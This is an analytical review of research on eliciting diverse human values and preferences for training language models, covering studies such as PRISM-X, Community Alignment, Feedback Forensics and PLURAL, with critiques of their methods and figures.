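For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when shown their instructions from 2023, 92.0% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Of the 20 topic groups, only personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

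This probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because people tend to endorse their own words when they see them, and anyone who left the text alone counted as unchanged. Of the participants, 46.8% edited their instructions. The average edit changed 121 characters, or about 20 words, in texts of around 40 words, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small. Some of these changes corrected spelling and grammar. Asking people again without showing them their earlier answers would have been a stricter test.

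### What people say while using an AI

What people tell an imaginary AI to do may differ from what they ask a real one to do during a task. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in February 2025. They started with a random sample of 700,000 and kept those in which the model's answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. Claude extracted the values from each conversation so that no person had to read it.

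| Most common values of users | Share of conversations | Most common values of Claude | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The table's figures for users and for Claude are not comparable because Huang and colleagues counted the two differently. To protect privacy, they counted a user's value only if the user stated it outright, but they counted Claude's values even when its answers only implied them. As a result, 54.9% of conversations have no recorded user value, while only 1.4% have no recorded Claude value. Huang and colleagues conclude that users express more diverse values than Claude does, but the counting method could account for much of that difference.

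The users' column includes clarity, directness and efficiency, which are close to the qualities on the researchers' lists. The lists therefore fit what people ask for while working on a task better than what they write about AI in general. Accuracy appears in only 1.4% of conversations, although almost half of the PRISM participants asked for truthfulness. Leaving out factual conversations probably lowered the 1.4% figure. Some of the values may also describe the user's own project, as when someone wants a cover letter to sound authentic.

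As another privacy measure, Huang and colleagues deleted any value that came up in only one or a few conversations. This could have removed wishes that matter greatly to a small community.

### Do people reward what they ask for?

Adding people's stated wishes to a taxonomy would achieve little if those wishes were unrelated to the replies they prefer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the two are related, using data from 1,396 PRISM participants and 29,347 replies. All the replies came from the first turn of a conversation, when up to four models answered the same prompt and the participant rated each reply from 1 to 100.

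For each of seven attributes, Chen and colleagues built a measure from the text of the reply. For safety, for example, they counted cautionary phrases. They then let the weight that a person gives to an attribute depend on how important the person had said it was:

weight = average weight + γ × stated importance

The weight is the number of rating points a reply gains when the measure rises by one standard deviation. Stated importance is relative to the person's other priorities. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. It averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes, with a standard error of 0.08, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

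The text measures may explain this weakness. For instance, participants did not find replies with more cautionary phrases any safer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried measuring each reply by how highly other participants had rated its model on the same attribute, and the average γ rose to 0.93. People who said they valued creativity gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average was −0.06, so the result does not simply reflect a liking for good models. However, it rests on only 21 models, and a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the rest.

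Length was not among the attributes, yet replies scored 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of added length, a stronger effect than any of the seven text measures had. The relative priorities people stated didn't predict who cared most about length, but their comments did. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This is a reason to ask users about concrete qualities as well as abstract ones.

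Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences between people. On a common scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies when everything else is equal. Identifying those people is much harder. Estimates of people's weights from two random halves of their conversations correlated at only about 0.02 on average across the features. Adding personal information improved predictions of which reply a person would rate higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, from a base of 65.8%. A better model with no personal information gained 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too little data to show how much a longer history would help.

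When users' statements and ratings diverge, the ratings are not always the better guide to what users want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how people who sincerely want accuracy can still reward inaccurate replies because they can't tell which ones are accurate. Kirk and colleagues also found that people in the *PRISM-X* conversations rated more sycophantic replies higher, even after controlling for length. A dataset that keeps only users' choices would record this preference for flattery without their stated wish for truth.

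### How people want an AI to learn about them

Users also have preferences about how a developer finds out what they want. At the end of the *PRISM-X* study, the 530 participants rated six methods for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a score out of 100.

| Source of information | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Active | 76 |
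| The user's ratings of replies | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood and personality | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, by camera | Passive | 36 |

Passive methods, which need no deliberate input from the user, scored 21.7 points lower than active ones on average. Excluding the camera from the comparison would reduce the gap to about 16 points. The participants may be more comfortable with ratings and data collection than most people, because they had just spent most of an hour rating replies and had agreed to let researchers link their answers across two years.

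Chat history came closest to the active methods on usefulness, at 71, but scored only 58 on control. Many people apparently expect an AI that remembers everything to be useful but dislike having less say in what it learns.

To fill in its taxonomy, AlignX uses a model to infer personality traits and psychological needs from people's comments, which resembles the second least popular method in the table. The most popular method is asking users to describe what they want, which can also reveal wishes that researchers never thought to list.

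## Can missing dimensions be found in people's choices between responses?

Researchers can look for what people's preferred responses have in common instead of writing a list of preferences in advance. This can reveal preferences that nobody thought to list, such as a dislike of clarifying questions. The method requires records of who chose which response and some way to describe how the responses in each pair differ.

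### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find missing dimensions in *Diverging Preferences* by reading pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed. They obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which can apply to the same pair.

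| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

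The two remaining causes also concern refusals and apply to 5% of pairs or fewer. Length, format and technical level already appear on the lists that researchers wrote by hand. None of the ten causes is a difference in values, although disagreements about safety come close. The categories are a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement beyond chance was just under 0.6 out of 1.

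Reward models do poorly on pairs where annotators disagree. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points when they diverged. The average gap was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie, so the model scored disputed pairs slightly more like clear preferences than like ties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, since a wide range can signal disagreement.

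*HelpSteer3-Preference* removes response pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, as HelpSteer2's cleaning did, partly because the task may have been "overly subjective". *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement more carefully. It separates causes in the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

### Letting a model find the differences

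It is practical to read a few hundred pairs of responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) automated the search with a three-step method and applied it to seven datasets. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways a dataset's responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices.

The first step is to find how the two responses in each pair differ. An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then compresses the result into 32 numbers, called features, and is trained to rebuild the original difference from them. On average, only about four features can be non-zero for any pair, which pushes each feature to represent one recurring difference, such as the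 use of emojis. Each dataset gets its own 32 features. Allowing more made them repetitive and hardly improved predictions.

In the second step, GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then reads up to 300 other pairs and uses only the description to judge which response has more of the quality. The researchers keep a description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature.

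The third step brings in people's choices, using the same logistic function, σ, as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. If β is positive, people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. This is a correlation, so the annotators may have been responding to something else.

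Because the first two steps don't use choices, a dataset's makers can run them before paying annotators. If they want to study religious values and no feature relates to religion, they can change the responses first.

The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the percentage-point change in a response's chance of winning when it has the quality.

| Dataset | Quality of the response | Change |
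|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion when asked | +11 |
| | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| | Refuses the request | −31 |
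| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by website visitors' votes between pairs of replies. Its voters vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a model that deflects unethical requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets without recording where each choice came from recreates the hidden context problem. Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to find and relabel harmful examples in LMArena. The resulting reward model scored 37% higher on the safety part of a standard test, with no loss in general performance.

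The PRISM results fit with many participants' written requests for neutrality, but they also show how hard neutrality is to get right. Replies were chosen less often both when they asserted opinions and when they declined to give any. Perhaps most people want something in between, or perhaps one group dislikes opinionated replies and another dislikes evasive ones. A single β for the whole dataset can't distinguish these cases. Opposite preferences can also cancel out, as with the experts and beginners. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's preferences changes a reply's chance of being chosen by only one percentage point, which could mean that people are indifferent or that they are evenly split.

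Estimating a separate β for each person avoids this problem if the dataset records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues estimated one for each annotator in Community Alignment and predicted new choices better with only a few examples per annotator. They could also limit the adjustment to selected features, so that a model learns that someone dislikes bullet points without also learning to flatter their political views.

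The 32 features capture much, but not all, of what drives choices. Movva and colleagues measured how well different methods predict the preferred response, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the features averaged 0.672, while those from a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. Annotators' own explanations matched at least one of a pair's active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

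The method probably misses some preferences. The 32 features may not include a difference that occurs in very few pairs. The method also has difficulty with truthfulness, the most common request in PRISM. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, and explain in the 2026 version of the paper that embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

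### Forty traits in PRISM

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, also analyse choices, but their main experiments start from a hand-picked list of 40 traits. The list covers format, tone, engagement with the user, safety and reasoning. For each pair of replies and each trait, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash says which reply shows more of the trait, or that neither or both do. The toolkit then compares these labels with people's choices:

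strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which the trait differs

Strength runs from −1 to 1. In PRISM, one reply was more formal than the other in 59% of pairs. People chose the more formal reply in about 64% of those pairs, which is an agreement beyond chance of 0.29. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.29 gives formality a strength of 0.17.

| Trait | PRISM | LMArena | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
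| More verbose | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.34 |
| More formal | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| More polite | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| More ethical considerations | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| More structured formatting | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.23 |
| More casual | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

PRISM's participants chose the longer reply about 64% of the time, and the more formal reply about as often. Length has a higher strength (+0.26) than formality (+0.17) because more pairs of replies differed in length (94%) than in formality.

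Weighting by frequency suits a summary of a whole dataset, but it hides traits that matter a lot in only a few conversations. In LMArena, one reply was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Voters chose the more offensive reply in about 87% of those pairs, yet the trait's strength is 0.005. A preference about religion could be just as decisive and as hard to see. In any case, none of the 40 traits concerns religion or tradition. Findeis and colleagues call the list necessarily incomplete, and the toolkit can also propose traits from the data.

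The labels are more reliable for some traits than for others. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. When they and Gemini both marked a trait as relevant, their labels matched Gemini's 95% of the time on which reply was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. PRISM's figure for factual correctness (+0.13) is therefore less reliable than its figure for verbosity.

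### When every response is secular

Analyzing people's choices can't reveal a preference between two kinds of response if they were never offered both. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that affirms their spiritual beliefs and expresses hope that their faith will bring them strength. Others would want a secular reply, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model that writes the candidate responses almost always produces secular ones, a religious annotator will usually have only secular replies to choose from.

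In the formula above, z for religion would then be zero in every pair, so β for religion could not be estimated from the choices. Recruiting more annotators, or more devout ones, would not help. The same problem limits what we can conclude from the ten causes in *Diverging Preferences*. Values may be missing from that list because annotators agreed about them, or because the responses rarely differed in the values they expressed.

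### Sixty everyday prompts in five countries

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared people's choices with what models write by default. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts covered ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?"

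Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3. One was the model's default response. For the other three, the researchers prompted it to vary the values and picked the results by hand. Two of these expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. The dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes for 70% of the prompts, and individualism or gender roles for the rest.

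The researchers scored each choice as 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, these averages clustered around the balanced point, but each quadrant contained a substantial share of people. The countries looked very similar on these prompts, even though social scientists use these axes to tell countries apart. This is another reason not to use nationality as a substitute for values.

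Chance probably accounts for part of the spread between people. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the Inglehart-Welzel axes, or seven per axis if the split was even. The main analysis leaves out choices of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. An American's score on one axis is therefore based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random three times would score 0.17 or lower, or 0.83 or higher, 30% of the time. A stricter test would check whether people who choose traditional responses for half the prompts also choose them for the other half.

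### What 21 models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Gemini. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response that participants had seen. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and axis.

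In English, nearly all the answers averaged out on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both axes. The models' answers were less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

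The 41% figure is rough. Each model's score averages many more prompts than each person's, so chance spreads people's scores more widely and pushes some people below the cut-off. Leaving out the default response also removes many cases in which people were content with what a model normally writes. Including those cases moved people's scores towards self-expression but left them evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values. The direction of the mismatch is more certain than its size, as people centred on the balanced response and the models did not. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure doesn't describe the newest ones.

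### Asking for responses that differ

Most preference datasets get their candidate responses by sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Each response is drawn independently, so one secular reply does not make the next one any less likely to be secular.

Even at a high temperature of 1, a set of four responses from one model included a traditional one for only 15% of prompts, averaged across models, and one with survival values for 30%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values. Suppose each response has the same chance, p, of being traditional. The chance of at least one in four is

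1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which gives p ≈ 0.04. At that rate, a set would need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and nobody wants to read 23 replies to the same question.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They implement it with only a prompt, which tells the model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" and does not mention tradition, religion or survival. With this prompt, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

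GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. Ordinary sampling produced four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new prompt, one reply suggested that the user might need human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed starting with five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. A user's choice among these would reveal something about how they think people should spend their time.

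### Can models learn from the new responses?

More varied responses are useful only if developers can learn from them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations and three sets of candidate responses: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3. They had GPT-4o act as an annotator who always prefers, for example, the more traditional response. They then tried to teach that preference to two Llama models with four methods:

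- showing the model ten preferred responses in its prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate preferred responses;
- DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses together;
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge compares the model's new responses with ones from the dataset.

The table shows how often the judge found the larger model's answers more traditional after each method than before. A score of 50% means no change.

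| Method | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Replies from PRISM's 21 models helped far less than negatively correlated samples from one model with a better prompt. The same pattern held for secular-rational, self-expression and survival values. Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was showing survival examples to the smaller model, which scored 42.8% with these samples and 49.4% with PRISM's replies.

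The single artificial annotator had a fixed, consistent preference, and the same judge graded the results, so a failure to learn must come mainly from what the responses contained. The paper overstates the result when it says that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from PRISM, because models trained on PRISM's original replies showed a weak effect, reaching 60% to 65% on survival values. The judge also makes mistakes. On 120 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 85.8% on the traditional axis and 78.3% on the survival axis.

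### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
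|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts answered by at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |

The last two rows matter most for finding missing dimensions. Several people's choices on the same prompt show where they disagree, and a longer record for each person shows whether that person's choices form a pattern. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which gives researchers another way to notice dimensions they hadn't expected.

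The analysis by Movva and colleagues suggests that the sampling method changed what the dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to talk about something that mattered to them or reflected their values. But PRISM's replies differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they bring up the environment or social justice. Smitha Milli co-wrote both this analysis and the Community Alignment paper, so the check isn't fully independent, but the analysis doesn't depend on the Inglehart-Welzel axes or on the judge that labelled them.

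The new responses also make annotators' choices harder to interpret. Replies that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, the largest effect in the results table. Annotators might care little about the environment, or they might have wanted a hotel recommendation without being told about sustainability. A model told to represent diverse values may push each one harder than a thoughtful person would, so annotators can reject a reply without rejecting the value it emphasises.

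The choice of prompts also limits what we can learn from the dataset. Llama generated the 1,146 preset English prompts and was told to avoid mental or emotional health, physical health and politics, among other subjects. A prompt about grief, the paper's own example, would probably have broken that rule. Annotators could raise such subjects in prompts they wrote themselves, but those prompts don't show how different people would choose among the same replies.

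The sample also has gaps. It covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia. All annotators needed some English, even those who chatted in Hindi or Portuguese, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but not on education or politics.

Negatively correlated sampling still depends on which values a model treats as diverse. Forty percent of its response sets had no traditional response, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the improvement only on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. A value that the model never expresses in its responses will stay missing, and counting traditional or survival responses will not reveal the omission.

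People can fill such a gap if they can write their own response. Before the main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants who disliked all the responses on offer could describe a better one, and for four more prompts participants wrote the reply they would have wanted. The researchers sorted these replies by the values they reflected, allowing for values outside the four dimensions they had in mind. The main survey focused on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes because these stood out. But each person saw only 14 prompts, and the samples were not representative, so the study could easily have missed a value that matters to a small minority.

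## Can values surveys be turned into preference data?

Values surveys cover beliefs that models rarely express in candidate responses, and their organisers have recruited representative samples in dozens of countries. But preference training needs choices between responses, and survey answers are positions on a scale, as *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had language models turn each answer into a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply.

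### From one survey answer to a pair of replies

Agarwal and colleagues started with the 2017–2022 round of the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. They reassembled 59 groups of questions that interviewers had asked together, then sorted the groups using a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, for example whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are basic convictions, such as belief in God. They also put personal practices, such as attending religious services, in this last category.

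The researchers kept only the prescriptive groups because the others don't indicate what an AI should recommend. Two of the researchers independently labelled all 59 groups and agreed on 79.7%. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive, added six more on review and dropped the remaining 18.

The sample has 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, whose sex, age and education closely match the population. For each respondent and each of the 41 groups, a model wrote five triplets. That makes 2,000 × 41 × 5 = 410,000 triplets, fewer than the roughly 500,000 the paper reports.

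One triplet is based on the survey answer of a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who had apparently told the interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike. In the first stage, a model received her demographic details, the question and her answer, and had to write a realistic request for advice and two short replies that took opposite sides. The model invented a factory where two accidents had happened in a month. Coworkers wanted to strike for better safety, and the user feared losing her job.

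In the second stage, a model expanded each short reply into a full answer, with instructions to keep the reply's position and argue for it convincingly. Agarwal and colleagues picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that one model's habits wouldn't dominate. The preferred reply tells her not to strike, to report the hazards through official channels and to protect her family's income. The rejected reply argues that management can't fire everyone and that her safety is worth fighting for.

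### What training on PLURAL changes

To check whether differences between countries survived this process, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a respondent came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. Its accuracy was 89.4% with the raw survey answers and 78.0% with the contrast between a respondent's preferred and rejected replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the 78.0% may reflect local details rather than values, because the models that wrote the replies were given each respondent's country. Subtracting the rejected reply from the preferred one removes only the details they share. Withholding the country from these models would be a cleaner test.

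Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions, such as whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average for each dimension with the country's GLOBE score. The average error was between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) lower than the untrained model's, though the abstract describes the 27.7% as an improvement on "strong baselines". Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

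| Training data for the Indian model | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| About 5,000 pairs from PersonaHub personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| About 5,000 pairs from PLURAL | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All 18,096 training pairs from PLURAL | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The PersonaHub comparison is the best evidence that the survey answers themselves help. Agarwal and colleagues kept the writing procedure and the amount of data the same and changed only the writers' input, from real people's answers to India-related personas. They ran this comparison only for India.

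Training on Community Alignment reduced the error moderately in India but not in Brazil, even though it supplied 53,988 pairs for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with about 18,000 per country from PLURAL. The comparison favours PLURAL because the test consists of dilemmas about values and every PLURAL pair is meant to differ in a value, while annotators for Community Alignment could choose a reply for any reason, including usefulness. The result suggests that PLURAL is better at changing the values a model expresses, which is different from predicting which replies users will choose.

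The five trained models also ended up much more alike than the five countries are. The average distance between two models' GLOBE profiles was 0.089, or 18% of the average distance between two countries (0.494). Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five models share. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of using DPO, preserved up to 30% of the distance between countries, so the training method is partly responsible for the models' similarity.

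Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would show how much of the improvement is specific to India. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *From Surveys to Narratives*. They trained models directly on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures and tested every model on every culture's examples of offensive language. Their measure equals 1 if each culture's own model does best on its examples, and a Llama model scored 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them, raised the score to 0.89, but the gain was only 0.02 for two other models. This is modest support for turning survey answers into situations, as PLURAL does.

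Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Evaluators picked the PLURAL-trained model's reply over the untrained model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. They picked it over the reply from a model trained on Community Alignment with a probability of 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil. Neither Brazilian result was clearly better than chance. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' GLOBE scores differed most, so the results don't show how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use.

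### Seven "values" that are not values

*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure but contains little about values. It starts with the ratings that PRISM participants gave to attributes of an AI. GPT-4o turned these ratings into 24,020 questions, each with one answer that fits the participant's preferences and one that contradicts them. The seven "value dimensions" are PRISM attributes such as fluency and factuality. They leave out the only PRISM attribute that concerned the user's own values. A user's ratings on these dimensions don't show what the user believes about religion, family or authority.

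Liang and colleagues report results for 75 countries, with GPT-4o's scores ranging from 0% in Honduras to 100% in Vietnam and Lithuania. But Agarwal and colleagues count only one PRISM participant from Brazil, so GPT-4o's 5.6% for that country is probably its score for a single person.

### How much do a person's answers reveal?

Survey answers are useful training data only if they help predict a person's views on questions the survey didn't ask. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower version of this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, rewrites the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads up to 200 of a person's statements and predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions in the same survey. The table gives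 results for answers simplified into broad positions, such as satisfied or dissatisfied.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, given nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
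| A small Llama model trained on the dataset | 74.7% |

All the untrained language models scored between 55% and 65%, so none clearly beat the rule of always choosing the most common answer. Looking up similar respondents added almost nine points, so the data does contain useful information. General-purpose models used it poorly, and even the trained model barely improved on the lookup.

A newer method predicts people's survey answers more accurately than plain lists of statements do. For *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise a person's answers in each area of the survey from a sociologist's point of view. They then removed one whole area, such as religion, and had the model predict the missing answers from the rest. Across 480 people in 12 countries, accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for plain lists in the style of IndieValueCatalog. The gain was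 13.7 points in Britain but only 0.1 in Egypt. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, which come from an easier task because Jiang and colleagues left some questions from every area in the profile.

Predicting a country's average is easier, since errors about individuals can cancel out. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real respondents' answers to the Inglehart-Welzel questions and had 12 models answer other survey questions as those people. Across ten countries, these personas usually predicted national averages better than demographic personas did, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana.

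The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the probability p that a model gives to each answer r on the scale:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

Setting T above 1 spreads the answers out but can also shift their average, so β is chosen to bring the average back. Without a correction like this, data from a model playing survey respondents will understate disagreement. PLURAL avoids the problem at the start because each triplet begins with a real person's answer.

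### Nobody chose the preferred reply

The Brazilian respondent never saw the two replies about the strike. Her interviewer asked about unofficial strikes in general, and she might make an exception for a factory with two accidents in a month. The preferred reply refers to "the position you've shared", although the user shared no position. The phrase is probably left over from the second-stage instructions, and a model could learn to favour replies that contain such phrases. In another published example, the user's family has grown rice in their village for generations, but according to his record, the respondent lives in a city of at least 100,000 people.

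Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey question and the respondent's answer. They also found that similar respondents rarely received near-identical prompts. But a triplet that looks faithful to a reader can still misrepresent what the respondent would choose.

For *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the ten Inglehart-Welzel survey questions into dilemmas with two options. Two people and a language model reviewed 300 of the dilemmas, and 98.7% passed by majority vote. The researchers then gave 65 Vietnamese people the survey questions and 30 of the dilemmas. Survey answers were significantly related to choices for only six of the ten questions, and for trust the correlation was negative.

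The correlations were strongest for the importance of God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and homosexuality (0.57). It is encouraging that views on religion and sexual morality are preserved in the conversion, because these topics are among the clearest omissions from the hand-written lists. Happiness, petitions, national pride and the choice between order and free speech showed no clear relationship, though a sample of 65 could easily miss a weak one. A similar test of PLURAL would have people answer the survey and then choose between replies generated from their own answers.

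### English, and what is typical of a country

All of PLURAL is in English. Agarwal and colleagues argue that using a single language makes it easier to isolate values, and that a model can write fluent Hindi while still expressing American values. That justifies generating the data in English, but it doesn't show that a model trained on that data will express the same values in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' values shifted between the two languages on the same prompts, so the trained models need testing in the languages their users speak.

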